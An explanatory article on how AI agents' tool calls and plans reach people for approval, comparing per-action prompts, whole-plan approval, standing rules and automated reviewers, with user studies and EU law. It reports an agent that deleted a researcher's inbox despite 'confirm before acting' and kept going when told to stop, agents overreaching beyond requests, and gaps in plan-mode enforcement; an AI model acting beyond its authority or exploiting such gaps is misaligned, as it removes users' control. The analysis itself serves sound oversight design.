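# Human approval of AI agents' action plans, and the record of who wrote and authorised them

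## How an agent's plan reaches a person for approval

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a mail account or a payment service. A reader can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate real software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same mistake by an agent may delete a file, leak a secret or send money to the wrong account. Many products therefore stop the agent and ask a person to approve what it is about to do. Products differ in where they stop it, and vendors and researchers disagree about what the person should be approving.

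### From a request to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which sends the model its instructions, runs the tools and passes the results back. *How Claude Code works*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses the word this way, describing the programming agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's equivalent product. The harness combines the user's request and other instructions into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool is "shell", and the arguments are the folder to work in and a command that prints a file. The harness runs the call,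 appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The model doesn't access a file or bank account directly. It writes a request, and the harness can pause to ask a person for approval before carrying it out. But the harness may not be able to contain every tool. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access to files and the network, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

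A plan is the agent's written list of intended steps, shown before it acts. In Codex, the agent writes a plan by calling a built-in tool with the steps as its argument. In the basic loop, the harness then runs whatever calls the model requests, whether or not they match the plan, unless a further mechanism compares them with it.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A user at a small company asks an agent to settle the supplier invoices. The agent can read files, make bank payments and send email. It proposes this plan:

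1. Read the invoices.
2. Pay invoice 4711 (1,240 euros to vendor A).
3. Email the auditor summary totals only.

Before the user makes a request, the user or an administrator can set standing rules that allow a kind of action, block it, or require the agent to ask first. After receiving the request, the agent may ask a clarifying question, such as which month's invoices the user means. It then shows the plan, and the user can accept it or send it back.

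Next the model requests the payment with a call that names the payment tool and gives the payee, account number, amount and invoice number as arguments. The harness can hold the call and show the user a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny this one call. If the user allows it, the harness sends the order to the bank and returns the bank's response to the model. The email to the auditor is a separate call and can bring up its own prompt. At the end the agent reports what it has done.

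Once an action has run, the user can object to it but can no longer prevent it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo an edit, but Anthropic warns that this safeguard does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Nor can it reverse a bank payment or a sent email. The last useful time to ask for approval of such actions is just before the tool call runs.

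A script can start Claude Code with no interactive user present to approve its calls. According to Anthropic, if the script sets no permission mode, current versions deny any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or program to handle approval requests in the user's place.

### What an approval attaches to

The widest approval covers a session, which is one continuous conversation with the agent. In Claude Code, the permission mode sets the baseline for what needs approval during the session. In manual mode, most file edits, shell commands and network access need the user's approval. Another mode lets the agent edit files in the working folder without approval.

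A person can also approve a kind of action. Claude Code's permission rules match a tool's name and a pattern in its arguments. According to Anthropic's glossary, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. The invented company might allow the agent to read anything in the invoice folder, require it to ask before every payment, and block it from emailing strangers.

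The user can approve a plan, which covers the steps listed for this task, or one exact tool call, such as a single payment of 1,240 euros to a specified account for invoice 4711.

Each of these contains something the others lack. The plan gives the order of the steps and the restriction on what the auditor receives, and a general rule about payments would capture neither. The account number appears only in the call, so a user who has approved "pay invoice 4711" may not have seen where the money will go.

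### Shown, decided, recorded, executed

It also helps to keep four moments apart, because an approval can go wrong between any two of them.

The harness shows the user a rendering of the call, which might include the payee and the amount but leave out the account number. Depending on the buttons, a click can approve the call only once or approve such calls from now on.

Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. A file like that can help to establish that a payment call ran. To establish later what was on the screen when the user gave approval, a system also has to store what it displayed at the time.

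The action the system executes may differ again. Claude Code lets users attach hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in its cycle, and a hook can alter a call's arguments after an automated review has passed them. Anthropic documents this case and says that the harness can refuse the altered call. Chen and colleagues also note that the action the model selects is not identical to the permission the system exercises. The call may be for 1,240 euros, while the stored bank credential would permit any payment.

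If the screen shows 1,240 euros but the bank receives an order for 12,400, the user's decision was reasonable and the log may be perfectly accurate, but the system failed to ensure that the order matched what the user saw.

### The design space of runtime approval

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) has the most detailed account of what products do at this step. In this position paper, Wang, Li and Tian argue that agent security depends on how people and agents interact and cannot be left to algorithms. They support this with a review of 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins, using data up to April 2026.

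They use "runtime approval" for mechanisms that pause the agent and defer a decision to a person, and they found it in 15 of the 21 systems. Only scope configuration, which limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach, was more common, appearing in 16 systems. Written policies appeared in 14. By contrast, only 5 of the 59 academic papers proposed a runtime approval mechanism.

Wang and colleagues picked widely used systems and relied on public documentation, so their counts describe well-known products and omit any mechanism that a company does not disclose. A system counts if it ships the mechanism, even if its users switch it off. Some of the 15 offer a setting that skips every prompt.

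The paper sorts the mechanisms along six dimensions. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the invented invoices.

| Dimension | Choices that Wang and colleagues describe | The invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| What is approved | A single call; a batch of related actions; a plan; a file change; an extension of the agent's permissions | The payment call, or the three-step plan |
| Granularity | Per command, per tool, per plan, per session, or varying with estimated risk | One yes per payment, or one for the payment tool |
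| Trigger | Every action; a step outside the sandbox; high estimated risk; a dangerous pattern; the user's own rules; low confidence on the agent's part | Ask whenever money leaves the account |
| Response options | Allow or deny; the same with memory; approve, edit or reject; graded tiers; approval with comments | Correct the amount, then approve |
| Fatigue mitigation | Remembered permissions; automatic approval inside a sandbox; risk screening; one approval per plan or session; no prompts | Stop asking about vendor A |
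| Information shown | A bare question; the raw command; the command with an explanation of its risk; a line-by-line comparison of old and new text; an abstract plan; a summary that opens into detail | "Allow this payment?", or payee, account, amount and invoice together |

"Fatigue" here is approval fatigue, the decline in the care people give to each request as requests accumulate.

Products differ widely in when they request approval, how much they show, and what the person can do in response. ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, request approval before each external call, let the person allow or deny it, and show very little about it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person change the call's arguments before approving. Devin, a software engineering agent, requests approval once for its plan and again when the finished code is ready for review.

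The dimensions also affect one another. The most common response option in production is allow or deny with memory, such as an "always allow" button. The button appears on a prompt about one call, but pressing it creates a standing rule for that kind of action. A user who presses it while thinking about invoice 4711 also approves later payments, possibly without noticing.

Wang and colleagues observe a second mismatch, between what a person is approving and the information they are shown. File changes and whole plans get the most detailed displays, while prompts about single commands, the most common in daily use, usually show one line of raw text. In the invoice task, the raw call would contain the account number in a form that an accountant might not recognise, while the plan would be easy to read but omit the number. Wang and colleagues compared product features and report no user study,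 so their observation does not establish how much worse people decide with the less detailed display.

The paper's map is already out of date on Claude Code, whose default it lists as asking about every action. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions in place of the user. The user can still write rules that force a prompt. Among other things, the second model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. This is close to what the paper calls intent anchoring, which checks each action against the user's stated task, and which it found in no production system. The paper's broader claim, that industry has settled on human approval because nothing automated is reliable enough, looks weaker than it did in April 2026.

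### Who wrote it and who allowed it

A user's approval shows who authorised an action, but not who wrote the instruction behind it. When several parties contribute to one text, the user may approve an action based on an instruction that someone else wrote.

Claude Code lets the user open the agent's proposed plan in a text editor and change it before the agent proceeds. Suppose the agent's draft of the third step read "email the auditor the invoices", and the user replaced "the invoices" with "summary totals only". The plan now has two authors, because the agent wrote nearly all of it and the user wrote the restriction. It has one authoriser, because the user approved every line. Vendor A put the figure of 1,240 euros on the invoice, the agent copied it into the plan, and the user left it unchanged.

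Text can also have an author but no authorisation. An invoice might include the sentence "our bank details have changed, please use the account below", written by vendor A or somebody posing as vendor A. Nobody at the company told the agent to act on that sentence, but it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request.

Harnesses label the parts of that stream. Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. The role does not reliably identify who wrote the item; for example, Codex itself writes a short description of the working folder and gives it the role "user".

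The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. If the agent sends the auditor the full invoices, it has either broken a restriction the user wrote by hand or strayed from its own draft, which the user merely accepted. These are different failures, and a record of only the final plan and the user's approval doesn't show which one occurred.

There are four competing views on what the person should approve. The first is that the person should approve each consequential action just before it runs. The second is that the person should approve the whole plan once, after which the agent carries it out without asking again. The third is that an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions, should do the routine checking, and the person should decide only on the actions it refers to them. The fourth is that each approval should be tied to an exact description of the action, usually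 through a short fingerprint computed from that description, so that the approval becomes void if the description changes.

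## The case for a person approving each consequential action

On this view, the harness should hold every tool call that could do real harm, show it to the person, and run it only if they agree. One reason is that the person may know things the agent doesn't. The user in the invoice example may know that vendor A delivered half the goods, or that the company is short of cash until Friday, and may not have told the agent either fact. *AgenticOS* (2026), a preprint that proposes an operating system for agents, gives one purpose of human confirmation as letting the user, or someone responsible in the organisation, check the operation against what they intended, the risks they accept and the state of the business. The preprint doesn't support this point with a user study.

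The person also sees the exact action they are approving. The tool call includes the account number, which the plan omits, so this is the first chance anyone has to notice if the number is wrong.

The approval prompt may also be the last point at which anyone can prevent the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people who grant permissions want to know not only whether an action is allowed, but also whether it matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. A prompt before the call directly addresses the first two of these further concerns, because the user can compare the action with the request and refuse it before there is anything to undo.

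For approval to work, the harness has to enforce it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, which the model could fail to follow. A harness that withholds the tool call until someone presses a button works whether or not the model follows instructions.

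The last argument concerns responsibility. *AgenticOS* argues that a high-risk decision needs an identifiable person who authorises it and answers for it. It proposes that the system record who confirmed the action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied. An automated reviewer can block a bad payment, but a company can't ask it to justify its decision to an auditor. This argument assumes the person could see what they were approving. If the prompt left out the account number, it would be unfair to hold the user responsible for which account was paid, and doing so wouldn't make the next payment safer.

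*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that even if every call is decided correctly, several permitted steps can add up to a result the user had ruled out. The more immediate difficulty is the number of approval prompts.

### Asking only where harm is large or hard to undo

Most people who favour per-action approval want risk-tiered approval rather than a prompt for every file the agent reads. Under this scheme, the harness sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to reverse, and requires a person's approval only for the upper tiers.

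AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the Amazon cloud company's guidance for customers building agents, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. Its baseline lets the agent read without asking, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, deletion of data and messages to outsiders. Stricter approval might mean one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel. The invoice agent could therefore open all the invoices without approval, but would have to stop for approval before making the payment and again before emailing the auditor.

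AWS insists that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request shouldn't make the final decision on an action's tier. An invoice could contain a line saying that payments to this vendor are routine and need no review, and a model that read it might lower the risk rating. The invoice's text can't affect a fixed rule that all payments need approval. AWS therefore wants deterministic logic to set the tier, combining the kind of action and its target with signals such as the time of day or a recent anomaly. A model's assessment may be an input if the fixed logic checks it.

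AWS also says that a prompt alone is not enough, and that the reviewer should see the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences, with the main factors highlighted so that nobody has to search the logs. If no one answers in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or default to a safe option, usually blocking the action. The log should record who the reviewer was, when they received and answered the request, and what they decided.

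Other designs divide actions in a similar way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts them by reversibility and by the damage a mistake would cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a tier between acting without notice and stopping for approval, in which the harness notifies the user and allows a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. That suits a draft email but would suit a bank payment badly, because the payment would go through without approval if the user was away from the screen.

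These documents give advice, but none of them measures whether people decide better when the harness asks for approval less often. The best result that Wang and colleagues found among risk-adaptive designs came from RTBAS, a research system that estimates risk and prompts the user only above a threshold. In its tests, RTBAS prevented all the targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. This is encouraging about where to place the prompts, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user would do on seeing one.

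### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which people sometimes cite in support of approval prompts, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it is more general than a rule about prompts. Under the text as amended in July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

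The Article then lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. A supervisor who watches an agent and can stop it might meet much of this without approving any action in advance.

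The Article comes closest to requiring per-action approval in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

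None of this applies yet. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. The areas it names under Annex III include recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure. Paying a supplier's invoice isn't among them, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the invented company's agent, though it could well cover an agent that ranked job applicants.

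An approval button wouldn't necessarily take the recruitment agent out of the high-risk class, either. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), classification under the Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much the system actually influences the decision, and may not change just because a person formally makes the final choice.

### Standing rules, and how broad ones empty the control

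A tiered system can still request approval too often. A bookkeeper who pays the same landlord every month gains little from a twelfth identical prompt. Products usually handle this with standing rules.

According to AWS, a person who grants an allow rule exercises judgement only once, when granting it, and doesn't see the later actions it covers. That can be reasonable for a rule such as "pay the landlord 900 euros to this account". AWS recommends limiting each rule to a specific command, resource or form of arguments, making it easy to review and revoke, and either excluding high-risk actions or having the person reconfirm them at set intervals. It advises against any rule that covers a whole type of operation without limits, because that removes human oversight from every operation of that type.

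Many users of Claude Code have written rules of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything that starts an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In practice, a rule that allows Python permits much the same things as a rule that allows the whole shell, because a Python program can delete files, upload data or start other shell commands. A programmer who added the Python rule to run some tests may not have realised how much it allows.

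According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its own automated reviewer, and they count settings rather than accidents. They also don't separate sessions on a disposable machine, where skipping the prompts carries little risk, from sessions on a computer full of customer data. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a person sees each consequential call. For many users of this product, a rule or a mode had already determined whether the call would be allowed. Anthropic responded by making the harness set aside the broadest allow rules whenever its automated reviewer is running. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which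 is the core of the per-action view.

A rule about Python interpreters means little to most people, but anyone can answer "may the agent spend money?" Users might therefore draw better boundaries, and draw them calmly before the agent starts work, if they could write rules about consequences. Yan tested this idea.

### An experiment with three designs

Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service in August 2026 and excluded anyone working in the software industry. After preregistered exclusions, 113 people remained. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions: sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the travel plans.

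The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a 35-dollar ride and messaging a roommate. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, add 12 dollars of travel insurance, buy a 25-dollar lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read recent bank transactions, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling. Several of these might seem helpful to a traveller, which makes them a fair test.

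Yan compared three designs:

- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With model review, a language model had judged every action before the study began. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant.
- With user-written rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

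All participants saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Per-action approval | Model review plus prompts | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
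| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). When Yan applied a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, the first difference remained statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce total time compared with per-action approval. Participants completed nearly all the required actions under every design, so the higher blocking rates didn't come from people refusing everything.

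The figures are weaker evidence about model review, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants and people made the final decision on each one in that group too. The 53.9% for model review measures how people answered seven prompts after software had removed eight others. The experiment did not measure how often a model would block overreach by itself. Yan's main comparisons were between the rules and each of the other designs, so the six-point gap between per-action approval and model review is a weak basis for preferring either.

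### Why the rules gave less protection

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most participants had therefore decided very little in advance. Their "ask" rules prompted them about 199 overreach actions. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133 at these prompts, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

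The pattern is clearest in the private information category. No required action touched private data, so a "never" rule would have stopped both overreach actions in that category without blocking anything the participant needed. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". When prompted, 15 of those 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. They couldn't have known beforehand that "never" wouldn't block any required action, and Yan accepts that keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

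It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with, which could have inflated the 66.8% approval rate. That can't explain the lower share of overreach blocked, because that measure covers all seven actions for every participant and includes automatic blocks. Perhaps people who have asked to be consulted take the prompt as a sign that the safeguard is working, and relax. The experiment can't confirm this, but participants did feel strongly in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

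Yan concludes that "ask" is a poor compromise between allowing and forbidding, and suggests that interfaces preview the prompts a rule would produce. A system might also offer narrower rules based on the user's past actions, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient but still asking about new ones.

The study is limited by its setting, an exercise of about eleven minutes with imaginary money, messages and a bank account. Yan, the sole author, had no access to an institutional ethics board and ran the study without formal ethics review, though participants gave consent and nothing touched their real accounts. Yan assigned people at random at first but later recruited more for the rules group alone. The result doesn't seem to depend on these later recruits, since among the 94 usable participants from the first phase, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval,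 although only 16 of those participants wrote rules. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment compares them as wholes and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

A real product might do somewhat worse, because Yan matched actions to categories by hand for the study. Yan also built working software in which a language model sorts tools into categories from their descriptions. In a test that simulated "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked.

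### What per-action approval still let through

Per-action approval blocked the most overreach in this experiment, but about 40% still went ahead. That figure is inflated by one mild case, a call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed and few people would regret. Without that call, participants approved 66 of 204 overreach requests, or about a third. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work file, twelve let it read their bank transactions, and only seven let it post publicly about their travels.

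A defender of the view can answer that overreach isn't the same as harm. Someone who accepts an offer of insurance for 12 dollars has made a decision, and the agent was right to ask. That is a fair point about the insurance, and it means the 40% shouldn't be read as an error rate. But people's answers were not very stable. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants about similar actions in general terms. In the rules group, 56 of the later overreach prompts were for an action the same person had earlier answered "never" to, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds. Others may have found the request harder to refuse once a helpful assistant was making it.

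This weakens the first premise of the per-action view, that the person knows what they meant, because they may know it and still not apply it when the prompt appears. Yan's prompts described each action accurately but did not show whether the day's tasks called for it, so participants had to check that from memory. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Showing the original request beside the proposed action would follow that advice, and might help people catch more actions they didn't ask for than a description alone does.

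Eighteen prompts is also a small number to review. That matters because, in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a long session than early on.

Risk tiers would reduce that load, but Yan's results give some reason for caution. The rules group saw fewer prompts than the people asked to approve every action, but approved more of the overreach. Sixteen of its 35 members chose "ask" for all four categories, in effect building a small version of the AWS scheme, in which harmless actions run silently and spending, deletion and outside messages wait for one person's approval. Yan doesn't report those sixteen people's results separately, and the sums at stake were small. The experiment also didn't test the second reviewer or separate confirmation channel that AWS allows for where the stakes are high.

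## The case for approving the whole plan at once

In Yan's experiment, participants in the per-action group answered 18 prompts for one simulated day. With plan approval, they would have made one decision, on the assistant's plan, before the day began. Several programming agents offer this as a "plan mode".

### How a plan mode works

In Claude Code, the user turns on plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or by typing "/plan" before a request. The agent can read files and run shell commands to explore the project, but must not change the code yet. It writes its plan to a text file and then requests a tool call that ends the planning stage. According to Google's documentation for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, the harness then checks that the plan file is in the permitted folder and isn't empty, shows the plan to the user and waits for a decision.

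In Claude Code, the user can approve the plan and leave later actions to the automated reviewer, approve it and review each edit personally, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. According to *Plan Mode*, users of xAI's coding agent can also comment on particular lines of the plan. The agent still shows them the plan for review if they have set it to approve everything else automatically.

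According to Anthropic, approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and switches the session to the permission mode that goes with the option the user picked. That option therefore determines what the agent may do next and who will check it, so approval doesn't by itself authorise the steps. The purest form of whole-plan approval, in which the user approves the plan and sees no further prompts, is available only in a session started with permission checks disabled.

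### What the harness enforces while the agent plans

The user gets an early say only if the agent can't act before the plan is ready. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, December 2025) examined how Claude Code prevented this and found that it relied mostly on instructions. The tools for writing files were still available in plan mode. The harness repeatedly reminded the model to edit only the plan file, and Ronacher could find no other enforcement. He concluded that a user could get similar behaviour by typing similar instructions, apart from the approval screen at the end. Such reminders have the same weakness as the "confirm before acting" instruction that failed to protect the researcher's inbox.

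Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now states that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made the bypass mode available. In those sessions, commands also run during planning with almost no prompts and no automated review. In other sessions, the automated reviewer normally allows or blocks shell commands during planning. If it isn't available, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set.

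Shell commands matter because they can change files just as an editing tool can. xAI's harness rejects edits to anything but the plan file, but xAI warns that a shell command can still write to other files, and so can subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of the work. A similar gap is listed for subagents in AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents. In xAI's product, tools from outside servers also follow the session's ordinary permission mode. If the invoice agent's payment tool came from such a server and the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, plan mode alone would not stop a payment.

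Other vendors restrict the agent more tightly during planning. Tabnine's coding assistant blocks all shell commands until the user approves the plan. OpenAI's Codex offers a read-only mode for planning, and the operating system enforces its sandbox, which should stop shell commands from writing files too. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a restricted set of tools that can't modify any files except the agent's own plans. A policy file sets that restriction, though, and users can customise it with their own rules.

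### Why an early decision about the goal might work better

Each prompt for a single action interrupts the user, and people reviewed such prompts less carefully as sessions went on. Deciding once on the whole plan leaves the user more time to read it properly. A user who spends three minutes on the invoice plan may still spend less time overall than one who answers a prompt for every file, payment and email.

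Mistakes are also easiest to correct at this stage. Changing "email the auditor the invoices" to "summary totals only" takes a few seconds before the agent starts, but nobody can recall the email once it has gone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked eight people to supervise existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end. One got a result so far from the request that the whole run was wasted, and thought an earlier pause would have let them explain what they meant.

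Probably the best reason to approve the whole plan at once is that a plan describes the work in terms the user can judge, which the raw arguments of a tool call often don't. The plan also shows the steps together, so the user can see, for example, that the agent intends to read the payroll file and later email a summary to a supplier.

The case for approving the whole plan at once applies mainly to tasks that require a decision. xAI recommends plan mode for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and suggests skipping it for renames and obvious fixes.

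### Rejected plans and rejected prompts

Anthropic's figures seem to support the argument. In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, the company reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts. It took this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than prompts.

A rejection rate doesn't measure how well people review plans. Users normally refine a plan by sending it back, which counts as a rejection. A user who asks for two changes and then approves the third draft has rejected two plans out of three, even if every draft was sound. Anthropic doesn't break down the 39% rejection rate by reason, so most of those rejections could be requests like "use the other library" or "do the tests first".

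Rejection is also more often the right response to a plan than to a permission prompt. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if so, even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A plan has many lines to disagree with, and users who turn on plan mode have already decided that the task needs some thought.

To measure how well people review plans, a researcher has to know which plans were flawed and check whether people rejected those and accepted the others. Anthropic did something similar for permission prompts by showing each of its paid testers a dangerous command, but its announcement reports no such test for plans.

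### An experiment with flawed and correct plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed results from 248 people recruited through an online platform. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment.

The experiment divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. Two groups could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and the other two had to accept it as written. Within each pair, one group could supervise the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action themselves. For the other group, the agent ran automatically. He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the agent had written a flawed plan and three for which its plan was correct.

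The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, to measure what they call calibrated trust. An answer scored 1 if the participant trusted a plan that the researchers had given the top grade of 5, or distrusted a plan with a lower grade, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the share of participants whose trust matched the grade. In the groups that could edit the plan, the researchers graded the edited version.

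| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Calibrated trust across the four groups | Plan grade without editing | Average grade in the two editing groups | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Both in one step, so the agent made only the first | 0.11 to 0.27 | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11 to 0.21 | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% |
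| Television repair | A last step that matched no available tool | 0.03 to 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% |
| Alarm | None | 0.80 to 0.97 | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% |
| Return flight | None | 0.82 to 0.90 | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 0.75 to 0.85 | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% |

Calibrated trust averaged about 0.5 in every group. With three flawed plans and three correct ones, a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 0.5. In the two groups that couldn't edit, participants trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, with 79% to 97% trusting each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusting each correct one.

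Editing didn't improve this, and it made the plans slightly worse on average. It helped with the currency task, where some participants noticed that two transactions needed two steps, but only 10% and 13% of the people in the two editing groups ended up with both transactions done correctly, compared with none in the groups that couldn't edit. Editing lowered the average grade on the three tasks with correct plans and on the repair task, whose plan was already flawed. On the alarm task, it also lowered the share of correct results from 95% to 75% when the agent then ran automatically. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. They also found editing more demanding and frustrating than leaving the plan alone, and were less confident in the plan afterwards.

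One participant wrote that planning was hard and that they had mostly kept the agent's plans because "they looked fine". He et al. think this probably explains the misplaced trust. The plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required, so they looked plausible whether or not they would work.

### How far the experiment counts against plan approval

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current model would probably write fewer flawed plans and carry out correct ones more reliably, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's products. The finding about trust may be more relevant to them, since a newer model's occasional bad plan is likely to look at least as convincing.

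A more serious limitation is that none of the flaws in the three flawed plans came from misunderstanding what the user wanted. The currency plan listed both transactions with the right amounts, but failed because the study's software turned each main step into exactly one action. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but spotting the violation was closer to debugging than to judging whether the plan matched a goal. The best argument for plan approval is that people notice when an agent has misunderstood them, and the experiment hardly tested that. Participants were also working on somebody else's errands, for an hourly wage and a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

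The calibrated-trust score is also weak because the researchers asked about the outcome but compared the answer with the grade of the plan's text. The credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time with no human involvement, so someone who trusted it was usually right about the outcome but still scored 0. The plan for the trip to Japan earned the top grade, so trusting it scored 1, even though automatic execution nearly always went wrong.

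### When the agent departs from the plan

The trip also illustrates the main objection to approving a plan once, which is that the agent may not follow it. In the second step, the agent was supposed to show the user the possible itineraries and ask them to pick one. When it ran automatically, it picked one itself, usually one that didn't fit the request, and a user who had approved every line of the plan would have had no warning.

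In the experiment, the agent had a plan with the top grade in 717 cases but still got the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right tool but filled in an argument incorrectly. In most of the others, it couldn't produce a valid action. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study most often encountered a related error, in which the agent's list of steps didn't match what it had done. In one case, the list gave 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July.

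An agent can also make a wrong payment without departing from the plan. The invoice plan omits the account number, so an agent misled by false bank details could pay a stranger and still appear to have followed the approved step.

Defenders of plan approval can reply that the user should approve the plan and then have something check each action against it. The Claude Code plan that Ronacher examined was unstructured plain text, so ordinary software would have little to compare an action with, and a person or a model has to read both. The user can do this by approving edits manually. This brings back the prompts, but they are easier to answer because the user can compare each action with a line they have already agreed to. Alternatively, the user can leave the checking to the automated reviewer, but it blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, which isn't quite the same as checking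 that they follow the plan.

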